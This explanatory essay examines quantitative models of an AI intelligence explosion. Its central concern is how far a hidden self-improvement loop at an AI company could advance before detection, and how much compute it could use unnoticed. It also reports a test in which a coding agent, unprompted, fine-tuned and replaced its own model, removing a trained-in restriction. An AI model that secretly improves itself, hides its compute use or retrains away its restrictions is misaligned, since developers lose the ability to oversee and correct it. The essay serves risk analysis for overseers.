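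Chan and colleagues use a similar equation with much stronger feedback and no initial speed-up. In their calculation r is about 1.4, the first doubling takes 4.5 months, and each later doubling takes 76% as long as the one before. Progress becomes ten times as fast as today after about 17 months. But in the first four weeks training efficiency rises by only about 15%, a fifth of a doubling. Davidson and Houlden would count each doubling of training efficiency as roughly two doublings of software, which makes the four-week gain about 0.4 doublings, compared with 2.5 in their median case.

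Over longer delays, r comes to matter about as much as f. After twelve weeks, raising either one to the top of its range while keeping the other at its median gives about 25 doublings, or more if the ceiling is farther away. If both are at the top of their ranges, software would reach the model's ceiling in under four weeks, using the footnote's conversion.

Doubling the pace of research, f, halves the time each doubling takes in the model, so one week at 32 times the ordinary pace produces the same gain as four weeks at 8 times or sixteen weeks at twice the pace. If automation made research four times as fast, a company would have to detect a hidden loop in a quarter of the time to limit it to the same gain.

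### How far to trust the numbers

Davidson and Houlden call the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and write that the exact numbers are "obviously not to be trusted". They assume smooth trends, so the simulation leaves out the possibility of a radical new method or a dead end soon after automation. They also do not model how AI would improve software, only how much research past improvements took. The model holds compute constant, but a real company would keep adding chips, so progress would be faster than the model predicts.

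In an online discussion of Forethought's paper, one critic objected that the mathematics looked far more rigorous than the evidence behind it, and asked, for instance, why better learning methods could improve on the brain by 3 to 30 times and not by 3 million. Davidson agreed that the estimates of the ceiling were especially speculative and that their range should be wider. When he raised the upper limit for learning beyond the human level from 10 orders of magnitude to 16, the probability of ten years of progress within one year rose by about 10 percentage points, while the probability of three years of progress hardly changed.

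The ceiling matters little over a delay of a few weeks, because the median loop completes only 2.5 of its 44 doublings in a month. The neglect of data is a more immediate problem, and Davidson called it one of the model's biggest weaknesses. Another reader pointed out that much recent progress came from training on existing text, and that more researchers could not find another such supply. The AIs would have to create their own examples and practice tasks, which could take a lot of compute, and a hidden loop has little to spare.

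The unit is also a problem because it counts gains in ability as extra copies of the AI. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) objects that the standard model implausibly implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, a leading researcher behind the early GPT models.

Davidson answered a similar objection in the discussion of Forethought's paper. He compares small differences in ability, such as how many average researchers would be as useful as one who is slightly better, and assumes that each further step up in ability helps by the same proportion. The model can then represent a genius as a huge number of copies, even though no real crowd could do the genius's work. But how much each step helps is uncertain. His median values imply that ten times as much effective training compute makes research about 4 times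 as fast, while his calculation from a survey of AI researchers gave only 2.2 times.

Without the conversion, Forethought's doubling time would be six months instead of three, and four weeks at eightfold speed would improve software by a factor of 2.3 instead of 5.5. Those four weeks would still equal 16 weeks of overall progress, because without feedback the equivalent depends only on the length of the delay, f and software's share of past progress. The claim that weeks of delay amount to months of progress is therefore more robust than any particular figure for the gain.

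The estimates could also be too low. Ord (2026) notes in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that a model of efficiency alone describes a workforce that grows in size but not in intelligence. He regards such a model as something of a lower bound, since an AI could also work on making itself smarter. Chan and colleagues likewise allow that gains in ability might be worth more than an equivalent increase in the number of copies, because even a very large number of mediocre researchers may be unable to replace one genius.

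### Improvements that wait for training

Ord uses the term "generation time" for how long AI research takes to complete one cycle of its feedback loop. If the generation time stays fixed, progress cannot become infinite in a finite time, however large each improvement is.

Davidson and Houlden tested a version of their model in which the AI uses some of its software gains to shorten training. Each time the pace of progress doubles, training time has to halve. The probability of three years of progress within one year hardly changed. But this version describes how training time changes over many rounds, and people might discover a hidden loop during its first training run.

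Losing the feedback would barely slow a four-week loop, since feedback adds less than a tenth of a doubling in that time. The delay matters more for how capable the hidden system is when people find it. The loop might have discovered methods worth four months of progress and still be running on a model only slightly better than the one it started with. Refining that model after its main training could put some of the methods to use sooner, though Chan and colleagues consider it unclear how far this can go. If the developer stopped the loop before the AI had trained a successor, the remaining methods would add nothing to the hidden system's capability, and the developer could use them in its own models.

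## The case that a few weeks can be decisive

In the median case of Davidson and Houlden's model, four weeks of hidden research yields about four months of ordinary AI progress. Those who expect faster progress think the same four weeks could take an AI from the level of a good researcher to far beyond any human. If so, whether people notice the self-improvement loop in the first week or the fourth might determine whether they can still stop it.

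### How the idea developed

The mathematician I. J. Good set out the basic argument in 1965. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one, and Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow. But his argument doesn't establish how fast this would happen. It is compatible with an explosion that takes fifty years, and with each new machine being a smaller improvement than the last.

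In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky asked what an AI gets back when it spends its intelligence on becoming more intelligent. Growth accelerates if each round of improvement makes the next productive enough, and fades if the returns fall too quickly. According to Forethought, he drew on chess programs, human evolution and economic growth, and argued for an explosion lasting "months or years, or days or seconds". Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 1*, suggests a reason to expect such speed. In his account, Yudkowsky thought human brains were very inefficient and human institutions even more so, which would make AI much better than people at AI research.

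The philosopher Nick Bostrom expressed the speed as a ratio in *Superintelligence* (2014):

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the skilled effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. In Davidson and Houlden's model, the parameter r compares much the same two things.

Bostrom also compared the length of the takeoff, the passage from human-level AI to superintelligence, with the time people need to respond. Political institutions could adapt to a takeoff lasting decades, but in one lasting hours or days, people would have to rely mostly on precautions they had already taken. Forethought describes him as uncertain about the speed but willing to consider days or weeks plausible. By this comparison, a four-week detection delay matters more the shorter the takeoff is, since it would take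 up 8% of a year-long takeoff and all of a three-week one.

### The forecast behind AI 2027

These early arguments contain few numbers. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, gave some in *AI 2027*, a scenario in which a company goes from automated coding to superintelligence in nine months. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) estimates how long each step would take with training compute fixed. It assumes the first milestone, automated coding, arrives in March 2027.

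| Milestone | What the AI can do | Median date | 80% interval | Software progress, compared with humans alone | Time humans alone would need to reach the next milestone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | Match the best human coder in AI research, but faster and cheaply | March 2027 | Assumed | 5 times as fast | 4 years, with a 15% chance of none |
| Superhuman AI researcher | Match the best human AI researcher, but faster and cheaply | July 2027 | March 2027 to March 2028 | 25 times | 19 years |
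| Superintelligent AI researcher | Far outperform the best human AI researchers | November 2027 | May 2027 to 2034 | 250 times | 95 years |
| Artificial superintelligence | Far outperform the best humans at every cognitive task | April 2028 | June 2027 to after 2100 | 2,000 times | – |

They get the dates by estimating how long people would need for each step without AI, then dividing by the speed-up. The step from a superhuman to a superintelligent AI researcher, for example, would take people 19 years, or about nine months at 25 times human speed and about four weeks at 250 times. Because the speed rises from 25 to 250 times during the step, the simulation gives a median of nearly four months, with an 80% interval from about two weeks to 56 years.

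In this forecast, the value of a four-week delay in detection depends on how capable the AI is when the loop starts. In that time, a superhuman coder would gain the equivalent of 20 weeks of human software research, a superhuman researcher about two years' worth, and a superintelligent one about 19 years' worth. Those 19 years would cover only a fifth of the final step, because the remaining improvements are much harder. But the AI keeps speeding up during that step, so the median time for it is only about eight weeks, and the bottom of the 80% interval is under four days.

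The speed-ups behind these dates rest on very little data. For the superhuman researcher, Kokotajlo and Lifland start from staff who work 30 times as fast. Each would have a thirtieth of the compute per hour of thought, which they estimate would cut the gain to a factor of 7. Having 30 times as many workers triples it, and raising everyone to the level of the best researcher multiplies it by another 2.5. They then deduct for blind spots that copies of one AI would share, which gives 26. A second method gives 24. This agreement is limited support for the estimate, because both calculations use the same factor of 2.5, which comes from a survey of eight current or former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Kokotajlo and Lifland set aside a third method's result, 417, because it felt too high.

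They also expect much stronger feedback than Davidson and Houlden, with r at about 4 instead of 1.2. Most of the difference comes from how they value new abilities. They point out that the chess champion Magnus Carlsen could study for billions of years and never match the best chess programs. No number of extra copies could make up for that kind of improvement. Davidson and Houlden's own model gives a roughly 20% chance that the explosion would be faster than the median in *AI 2027*.

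Lifland has since become less confident in a takeoff that fast. In the AI Futures Project's revised forecast, *AI Futures Model* (December 2025), he gave a 60% chance of going from fully automated coding to superintelligence within three years and a 30% chance within one. The earlier 2025 forecast had given roughly even odds for one year, though from a slightly different starting point. Without Lifland's adjustments, the new model's figures were 43% for three years and 26% for one. Kokotajlo called it the best model available but wrote that he trusted it less on takeoff speed than on when AI would automate coding.

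In the new model, the fastest takeoffs usually come from better research taste, the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them. Faster coding matters less as compute for experiments runs short. Kirgis and colleagues' agents did all their own engineering but lacked research taste and tested their ideas badly, so they would be a poor starting point for a takeoff that takes weeks.

### A fast case within Forethought's ranges

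Weeks can also be decisive in Davidson and Houlden's model with values inside their ranges. Suppose research starts at 32 times the ordinary pace (f = 32) and r is 3.6, the highest values they allow, while p stays at its median of 0.3. Suppose also that software can improve only a millionfold, or about 20 doublings, the lowest ceiling in their range for training efficiency.

The first doubling takes 13/32 of a week, or 2.8 days, and the second takes 86% as long. The doublings keep getting shorter until one takes about 14 hours, then lengthen as software nears the ceiling. The loop reaches the ceiling after about 3.3 weeks.

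| Detected after | Doublings of software | Gain in software |
|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 2.8 | 7 times |
| 2 weeks | 7.5 | About 180 times |
| 3 weeks | 17 | More than 100,000 times |
| 4 weeks | 20 (the ceiling) | About 1 million times |

If a developer detected this loop after one week, the AI's gain would be only a little larger than the median loop's gain after four weeks. After four weeks, the hidden AI would have made every software improvement possible in the model. If analysts spent the third week mistaking a real alert for a badly configured experiment, the gain would grow about 900-fold during that week.

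Unlike in the median case, most of the gain here comes from feedback. At a constant speed, software would improve by a factor of 920 in four weeks, and feedback makes that gain more than a thousand times larger. If r never fell, the shrinking doubling times would add up to only about 20 days, after which the formula gives infinitely good software.

The distance to the ceiling has little effect on how soon the loop reaches it. Measured in the smaller doublings the model uses for software, the same ceiling could be 48 doublings away, equivalent to six years of overall AI progress. The loop would still reach it in under four weeks, but some doublings would take less than two hours. It is hard to see how even a very fast AI could run and interpret the necessary experiments in that time.

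This case is also at the edge of the ranges. Davidson and Houlden draw f and r independently, and the chance that f is at least 16 and r at least 2.4 is only about 5%. With f at 16, r at 2.4, and the same p and ceiling, software would improve by a factor of about 2.4 in one week and 100 in four, and would reach the ceiling after about ten weeks. These figures also assume the loop has all of a company's compute.

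### The time it takes to train a successor

A hidden self-improving AI that people find within weeks has no time to train a new leading model with its better methods. The scenario of rapid gains depends on that feedback from better methods to better models.

Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) replies that the AI could use some of its software gains to shorten training. If software has to double five times before research runs twice as fast, the AI would need a sixth doubling to make training twice as fast as well, so acceleration would take about 20% longer.

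Retraining slows progress more in the most extreme explosions. If one doubling of software were enough to double the pace of research, retraining would raise the number of doublings needed to two. The fast case above is less extreme, since software initially has to double between four and five times. Davidson and Houlden's adjustment for retraining delays the loop's arrival at the ceiling by only about three days.

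But this reply assumes that training runs have already become shorter by the time research is this fast. Forethought also modelled a developer whose first fully automated researcher took 100 days to train. In this scenario, software efficiency initially doubles about once a month, roughly ten times today's pace. The developer uses half of its training compute to find better methods and half to keep training the AI with them.

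After 60 days, each unit of training compute achieves four times as much as at the start. But the total effective compute used to train the model is only 1.6 times what it was, because the original 100 days still make up most of it. On the same assumptions, the total would grow by only about 20% in four weeks.

Forethought calculated how many months would pass before the formula gave infinite capability, its marker for the end of the explosion:

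| Doublings of software needed to double the pace of research | Without retraining | First training run of 30 days | First training run of 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 months | 16 months | 27 months |
| 3 | 5 months | 10 months | 16 months |
| 1.5 | 1.3 months | 3.2 months | 4.6 months |

Retraining makes the explosion two to three and a half times as long. Even the fastest version then lasts more than three months, so a four-week delay would take up less than a third of it. In the versions with retraining, the first doubling takes weeks, compared with days in the fast case. A faster start would produce better methods sooner, but the 100 days of training already in the model would still dilute their effect.

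Whether weeks can be decisive depends partly on how suddenly a company automates its research. If AI had sped up research gradually, the company would have had reason to shorten its training runs, and a hidden self-improving AI could benefit from the shorter runs. After a sudden jump, the AI would start with three-month runs and have little chance to build on its own improvements before people found it. Forethought considers an intelligence explosion in under ten months unlikely unless training runs have already fallen to a month or less, or the AI can improve a great deal without retraining.

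### Gains that need no new model

Some improvements take effect almost at once. An AI can write better instructions and tools for itself, send easy tasks to smaller models, or store its internal numbers less precisely so that it runs faster on the same chips. Davidson and Houlden estimate that r would be between 1 and 2 if they counted only gains in running efficiency, so progress could accelerate even if the AI got no smarter.

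The estimate is indirect, however. It starts from data on how efficiently researchers could train image-recognition systems, then adjusts for the difference between training a model and running it. The paper also warns that improvements made after training may run out quickly when the underlying model stays the same. At the paper's median value of p, ten times as many copies would only double the pace of research, and those copies would share the original's weaknesses in judgement.

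Training a smarter successor would also run into the shortage of data, since human experts can't supply examples of work beyond human ability. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* predicts that this will slow an explosion without stopping it, because AI systems can already produce better-than-human data through reinforcement learning (training by trial and error). But even a modest slowdown matters to a forecast in which everything happens within a month.

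### A kind of AI that needs little training

Byrnes expects superintelligence to come from a different kind of AI, one that trains quickly from the start. He thinks language models will never reach superintelligence because their power comes almost entirely from imitating human text. Instead, he expects researchers to discover a fairly simple learning algorithm resembling the one in the human brain. His main evidence is that the brain's design has to fit in a small genome and changed little after humans split from chimpanzees, yet it was enough for people to invent farming, science and computers.

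He estimates that a system of this kind could learn to think at human level and speed on a single consumer graphics card. Training it from scratch to the level of an adult human might take a couple of weeks. He guesses that going from a seemingly irrelevant system to superintelligence would take between zero and two years, and at most 30 person-years of research. In the fastest case, a single training run could cover that whole progression in about a week.

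In Bostrom's terms, Byrnes expects low recalcitrance, while Kokotajlo and Lifland expect enormous optimisation power. The takeoff Byrnes describes would be sudden even if people did all the research, so it wouldn't need a hidden self-improvement loop. It would also give little warning, because he expects superintelligence to arrive before the developers have finished testing the system, and perhaps before they have used it even inside the company.

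Byrnes's estimates rest mostly on his own reading of how the brain works, and nobody has built such a system. If a much better method exists, it is fair to ask why well-funded researchers haven't found it. He answers that a problem can go unsolved for a long time despite large rewards and still have a simple solution. That is possible, but it isn't evidence that this problem has one. He also compares language models to ordinary research tools such as search engines. METR's finding that AI caused most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic makes that comparison harder to defend, though it doesn't show that language models can reach superintelligence.

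Byrnes doubts that language models will discover the new method on their own, so his scenario is more likely to begin with human researchers than with a hidden loop at a large company. If a hidden loop did discover the method, though, its small share of compute would no longer limit it. At his estimate of a couple of weeks per training run, the loop could train a human-level system from scratch and then a successor before a developer with a four-week detection delay noticed either.

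## Does AI research speed itself up when compute is fixed?

On a fixed set of chips, AI research keeps accelerating only if better software more than makes up for the growing difficulty of further improvements. In their paper for Forethought, Eth and Davidson illustrate this with an imaginary AI that writes one research paper a month. Its first two papers, which take two months, double the efficiency of its software, so the same chips can run two copies, which write two papers a month. If the next doubling takes three papers, the copies finish it in a month and a half, and the one after that comes sooner still. If the second doubling takes six papers instead, they need three months and progress slows. If it takes four papers, twice as many as the first, the pace stays the same.

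In this example, r, the returns to software research, is about 1.7 if each doubling takes 1.5 times as many papers as the last, and about 0.6 if each doubling takes three times as many. The break-even value of r is 1.

### Estimates from past research

Researchers estimate r by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast the effort behind it has grown. For algorithms of all kinds, Eth and Davidson take a median improvement of 28% a year. American programming jobs and computer science degrees grew by about 7% a year. Dividing the first figure by the second gives an r of 4. They take the estimates for individual fields from Epoch AI:

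| Field | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 (range 0.8 to 2.4) |
| Learning to play games from less data | 1.6 |
| Solvers for logic problems | 3.5 |
| Algorithms in general | About 4 |

Eth and Davidson consider image recognition the most relevant of these fields, but the figure for that field covers only training efficiency. They think improvements made after training might double r and new abilities might double it again, so they estimate r at roughly 1 to 4. They then lower the range to between 0.5 and 2, because past researchers got more computing power every year and an AI on fixed chips would not.

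The final range allows opposite outcomes. Suppose the first doubling takes a month and parallel researchers never duplicate each other's work. With r at 2, each doubling takes 71% as long as the last, and the formula gives infinitely good software after about three and a half months. With r at 0.5, each doubling takes twice as long as the last, and software improves a little more than tenfold in a year. Both loops complete one doubling in the first month, so r makes little difference if the developer detects the loop within four weeks.

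Even a loop that slows down can produce large gains. Eth and Davidson calculate that with r at 0.7 and a first doubling that takes one month, software would improve about 30-fold in a little under a year.

The reduction for fixed compute is a judgement rather than a measurement, and without it the range would contain no values below 1. Some reduction is reasonable because each new generation of chips let researchers try methods at a new scale, where easy improvements were still available. Chan and colleagues give the example of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which brings large gains in big training runs but fairly small ones in little runs. If growing compute enabled some of the past progress, the records overstate r.

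Other errors could make the estimates too high or too low. Ho and Whitfill, whose estimates Chan and colleagues use, measure research effort by counting the people who have published papers in a field. If they define the field too narrowly, they miss contributors from neighbouring fields. Their central estimate for language models is 1.9, with a 90% interval from 1.1 to 3.2. Economists have tested the underlying growth models only on technologies that improved by a few percent a year.

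Chan and colleagues conclude that diminishing returns would probably not prevent an intelligence explosion, but they stress how limited the data are. Their paper has 22 authors, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who pioneered modern AI, as well as Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. The list shows that people inside and outside the AI companies take the possibility seriously. However, the paper isn't an independent check on Forethought's estimates, because Eth and Davidson are also among its authors.

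### Whether thinking can replace experiments

How far to lower r depends on whether more thinking can make up for a fixed supply of experiments. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate this from four AI companies' spending. Their data cover DeepMind from 2014 to 2024, OpenAI from 2016, Anthropic from 2022 and DeepSeek from 2023, which gives fewer than 30 yearly observations.

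They estimate the elasticity of substitution between compute and research labour, which is the percentage by which a company raises its ratio of compute to staff when staff become 1% more expensive relative to compute. If it is above 1, the two are substitutes, and a company with enough researchers can manage with little compute. Erdil and Barnett assume it is below 1, which makes the two complements.

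Compute became much cheaper relative to staff over the period, and the companies came to use far more of it per employee. In Whitfill and Wu's basic version, this gives an elasticity of substitution of 2.58 (standard error 0.34), so compute and labour are strong substitutes.

Their second version assumes that a useful experiment has to be nearly as large as a leading model's training run. Those runs grew so fast that the cost of each experiment rose faster than wages, even as chips got cheaper. Yet the companies did not replace experiments with staff. The estimated elasticity is -0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. A negative value is impossible in the model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

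If the elasticity is above 1, a software explosion is possible, provided that ideas don't become harder to find too quickly. If it is below 1, fixed compute limits how much research even an unlimited number of AIs can do. An explosion would then require each discovery to make the next one so much easier that a constant number of human researchers could have set it off. Whitfill and Wu find this fairly implausible.

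The elasticity also affects the initial speed-up, f, which matters more than r over a few weeks. The table below applies Whitfill and Wu's equation to Davidson and Houlden's automated workforce, which has 900 times the labour of the people it replaces. The calculation assumes that labour and compute have equal weight at the start and that nobody duplicates work.

| Elasticity | Where the value comes from | Speed of research with 900 times the labour | Speed with unlimited labour |
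|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Whitfill and Wu, near-frontier experiments | 1 | 1 |
| 0.7 | Erdil and Barnett | 4.5 times | 5 times |
| 0.89 | Whitfill and Wu, basic version with adjusted compute prices | 15 times | About 300 times |
| 1 | Davidson and Houlden | 30 times | No limit |
| 2.58 | Whitfill and Wu, basic version | About 300 times | No limit |

If software ordinarily doubles every three months, a loop with the first elasticity would improve it by a factor of 1.2 in four weeks, the same as ordinary research would. The factor would be 2.6 with the second elasticity and about 25 with the third. The last row is hard to believe, because at 300 times the ordinary pace software would double about every seven hours. The companies' past spending can't show whether compute and labour would still replace each other so easily with 900 times the labour.

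Whitfill and Wu repeated the analysis with different years, with DeepMind alone and with other price data. The second version always indicated complements. The basic version was less stable than their description of "qualitatively similar" results suggests. When they calculated the price of compute differently, its elasticity estimate fell to 0.89, below the threshold of 1 between complements and substitutes.

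The data on research compute are the weakest part of the study. Whitfill and Wu relied on a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024, and they applied that ratio to every company in every year. This assumption holds constant the number of near-frontier experiments a company can run, which is a serious problem for a study of how companies choose that number. Cunningham and colleagues cite a very different estimate for OpenAI in 2024, in which experiments took 90% of research and development compute and final training runs 10%. They call Whitfill and Wu's findings inconclusive.

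The better version is probably the one that more accurately describes how large experiments have to be. Eth and Davidson point out that before training GPT-4, OpenAI predicted some of its properties from models trained with less than a thousandth of the compute. If that worked for every discovery, a developer could replace one full-size experiment with a thousand small ones. In Whitfill and Wu's second version, this would speed up research without removing the limit, since the number of experiments would still be fixed. Research would keep accelerating only if AI kept getting better at learning from small experiments. In a four-week loop, though, a single large improvement of this kind could matter more than whether the acceleration lasts.

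### Two conditions for an explosion

The usual estimates of r treat AI research as one kind of work, in which enough weak researchers can replace a strong one. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Karthik Tadepalli of the research organisation GovAI instead divides research into many tasks, some that AI can do and others that only people can do. Progress on one task cannot fully replace progress on another.

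AI can then improve in capability, which is the share of research tasks it can do at all, or in efficiency, which is how much research it produces per unit of compute on the tasks it can do. Unlike in everyday use, an AI that writes better code with the same compute counts as more efficient rather than more capable.

A software explosion needs both to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, AI finishes its own tasks ever faster while the work that only people can do holds everything up. If only capability improves, the same compute has to cover more and more tasks, so each one gets less. Tadepalli expresses the two conditions as ratios of growth rates:

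efficiency returns = growth of efficiency / growth of research effort > 1

capability returns = rate at which the human-only share shrinks / ((1 − σ) × growth of research effort) > 1

Here σ is the elasticity of substitution between research tasks, which he sets at 0.61. The efficiency returns are much like r, but they concern the cost of running AI instead of training it. The lower of the two ratios determines whether progress eventually accelerates.

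The efficiency returns are simpler to calculate. Tadepalli estimates that efficiency grows about 2.5-fold a year and the staff of leading AI companies about 2.4-fold. On a logarithmic scale, efficiency grows 1.07 times as fast as staff.

To calculate the capability returns, he has to estimate a share that nobody has published in enough detail. He uses METR's time horizon, which is the length of task an AI completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person needs. The horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023, and he attributes 46% of that growth to software. Long tasks make up only part of research work, so a longer horizon leaves less for people to do. He estimates that each doubling automates about 60% of the remaining human work, which gives capability returns of 3.45.

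He then ran 200,000 simulations with values drawn from the uncertainty in each input:

| Condition | Central estimate | 95% interval | Simulations that meet it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency returns above 1 | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 | 56% |
| Capability returns above 1 | 3.45 | 0.60 to 8.22 | 85% |
| Both above 1 | – | – | 49% |

The capability condition alone held in 37% of the simulations, and the efficiency condition alone held in 7%. Tadepalli warns against treating the 49% figure as the probability of an explosion, because it depends on the ranges he chose. He is more confident that efficiency is the likelier obstacle, because it had the lower returns in 80% of the simulations.

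Knowing the true rate of efficiency growth would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, compared with 24% for knowing all the other inputs together. The estimate of that rate combines four sources, which give different efficiency returns when used alone. The falling price of running open models, which has half the weight, gives about 1.4. Estimates from the training of language models and image-recognition systems give 1.2 and 1.1, respectively. The fourth source, which counts only the language-model improvements that help equally at every scale of compute, gives 0.1.

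The capability estimate looks safer, but the 60% figure comes from only 15 tasks that took people more than four hours. If Tadepalli had included every task longer than one hour, the capability returns would have been about 1.4, still above 1 but with much less room for error.

The largest omission from Tadepalli's model is compute for experiments and training. All compute in the model runs AI researchers, so a shortage of experiments cannot slow them down. With Tadepalli's alternative growth rate for research effort, which includes compute for experiments, the efficiency returns fall from 1.07 to 0.8 and the loop would slow down. The model also leaves out any special benefit from AI that chooses research directions better than the best people, which drives the fastest takeoffs in the AI Futures Project's forecasts.

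The model also fits a hidden loop poorly because it always requires human researchers, and a hidden loop has none of its own. In the model's equations, research produces nothing if no one does the human-only tasks, however small their share. A real loop could do those tasks badly, avoid them or copy the results of the company's staff. Once AI could do every task, the capability condition would no longer apply and efficiency alone would decide the outcome, though Tadepalli says full automation would need a different model.

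### What the developers have measured

AI companies have data that could narrow these ranges, but they mostly publish measures of how much work AI does. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (2026) divides the company's model research into 378 categories, weights each by the staff time it takes and rates how far AI has automated it. According to Chan and colleagues, AI did 1% of this work with at most high-level human supervision in March 2026, and 26% in August. The figures are self-reported, and Tadepalli could not use them because Anthropic did not publish the list of tasks or their ratings.

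The index corresponds roughly to capability in his model. In the model, if AI could do 26% of research and had unlimited compute, research would run at most 2.2 times as fast as with people alone. At 60% the limit would be about 10 times, and at 90% more than 350 times. The comparison is loose, since work that Claude leads under supervision still needs people, and AI also speeds up work that people lead. But it shows why a rise from 1% to 26% can speed up research only modestly, while a similar rise later has a very large effect.

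In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that, by its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks of a few days under human direction. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) adds that more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours still needed human intervention. Chan and colleagues note that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days. An automated intern could do much of the work in a hidden self-improvement loop, but it would have no person to tell it what to try next.

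Neither measure gives a value for r, because neither relates progress to the effort behind it. METR's estimate of the acceleration at Anthropic comes closer, since it is based on measured results. But compute and staff were growing too, so the faster progress does not show that AI could sustain the acceleration on fixed chips. Cunningham and colleagues' model gives an estimate of 9%, below the 15% needed, which suggests that AI could not yet sustain it, but that calculation assumes a return to research of 1.

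More detailed spending figures would help, so Cunningham and colleagues ask companies to break down their research budgets into staff, experiments and AI labour. A company could test whether labour can replace experiments by giving its teams randomly chosen amounts of each and comparing their progress. That would be expensive, so they also suggest a survey in which research managers estimate how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

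## How much compute could a hidden loop use?

In published models of a software intelligence explosion, the AI has all of a developer's research compute. An AI that improves itself in secret has only the compute it can use without anyone noticing. This slows its research, but less than proportionally. In Davidson and Houlden's model, a hidden loop with a tenth of the compute would still do research at about a quarter of full speed.

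### Running researchers, testing ideas and training models

A self-improving AI needs compute to run its AI researchers, test their ideas and train better models. Running the researchers probably takes the least. By Chan and colleagues' estimates, a thousand research tasks of up to eight hours each would use 0.005% of the tokens that OpenAI can generate in a day. Even if the true share is ten times higher, it would be small compared with the tokens that agents already use on work for staff.

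Experiments are harder to hide because some have to be large. A small test looks much like those a company's researchers run every day, but a large one occupies chips that other teams are waiting for. Forethought thinks the most important experiments use about as much compute as training a leading model. A hidden loop could rarely run an experiment that large.

Training a new leading model is the hardest use of compute to hide, because it occupies a large block of chips for about three months. With a tenth of those chips, the same run would take two and a half years. An AI that has only weeks would have to refine an existing model instead.

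Refining a model takes far less compute, and an agent may do it without being told to. TechRadar's *Irregular AI lab spots agents switching models without humans instruction* describes a test in which the AI lab Irregular had a coding agent maintain an application that translated ordinary language into an invented query language. Irregular told the agent that users were getting wrong answers. The agent fine-tuned the AI model behind the application, instead of changing the application's code, and deployed the new version. The agent ran on the same model, from Alibaba's open Qwen family, so it had retrained and replaced its own model. In another test, the retraining removed a restriction that Irregular had trained into the model.

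Irregular ran these tests in a secured environment and gave the agent full access to the machine. The agent had no need to hide, and its narrow repair did not improve its research skills. A hidden loop would have to repeat the training step many times, with each version better at research than the last. Still, the test shows that one agent can do that step as part of an ordinary job.

### The cost of a small share

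Davidson and Houlden's equations give a rough value for the slowdown. Suppose a hidden loop has a share s of both the AI labour and the compute for experiments. In their equation for research input, labour then contributes a factor of s^α and experiments a factor of s^(1−α), so research input is s times what it would be with all the compute. The speed of software progress depends on research input raised to the power λ, which gives:

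speed with share s = speed with all the compute × s^λ

Davidson and Houlden set λ at 0.6. At that value, a tenth of the compute gives 25% of the speed, and a hundredth gives about 6%. Speed falls by less than compute because a smaller effort duplicates less of its own work. The table applies this to their median and highest values for the initial speed-up. It assumes that software ordinarily doubles every three months and that there is no feedback.

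| Compute share | Speed, if all the compute gives 8 times the ordinary pace | Gain in four weeks | Speed, if all the compute gives 32 times | Gain in four weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 8 times | 5.5 times | 32 times | About 920 times |
| 10% | 2 times | 1.5 times | 8 times | 5.5 times |
| 1% | 0.5 times | 1.1 times | 2 times | 1.5 times |
| 0.1% | 0.13 times | 1.03 times | 0.5 times | 1.1 times |

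With the median speed-up, the loop needs about 3% of the compute just to match the ordinary pace of software progress. Today's AI would need much more. METR's assessment of Anthropic implied that software progress there was about 2.8 times as fast as before. With a tenth of the compute, it would fall to 0.7 times the old pace, even if the agents could work without people.

Feedback doesn't change the slowdown from having less compute, because in the model the compute share affects how long the first doubling of software takes, but not how much faster or slower each later doubling is than the one before. Every stage of an explosion therefore takes about 4 times as long with a tenth of the compute and 16 times as long with a hundredth. The fast case described earlier, in which software reached its ceiling after 3.3 weeks, would take about 13 weeks with a tenth and a year with a hundredth.

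The penalty also doesn't depend on whether labour can replace compute, because the loop loses the same proportion of both, but it does depend on λ, which is uncertain. The lowest value in Davidson and Houlden's range for p implies a λ of 0.3 if labour and experiments have equal weight. With a tenth of the compute, an eightfold speed-up would then fall to fourfold. If researchers never duplicated work, λ would be 1 and the same loop would run at 0.8 times the ordinary pace.

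Davidson and Houlden estimate the initial speed-up with a slightly different equation, in which duplication reduces the value of extra researchers but not of extra experiments. Losing experiments therefore reduces the speed-up more. The speed-up is multiplied by s^0.8, so having a tenth of the compute reduces an eightfold speed-up to about 1.3-fold instead of twofold.

AI researchers interviewed for the *AI 2027* forecast gave a much milder estimate. Forethought reports that they expected to make progress at 60% of their usual speed with a tenth of the compute. Most of the difference arises because they were considering a cut in compute alone, with no change in their own working time. A hidden loop with a tenth of the chips would also have only a tenth as many AIs doing research.

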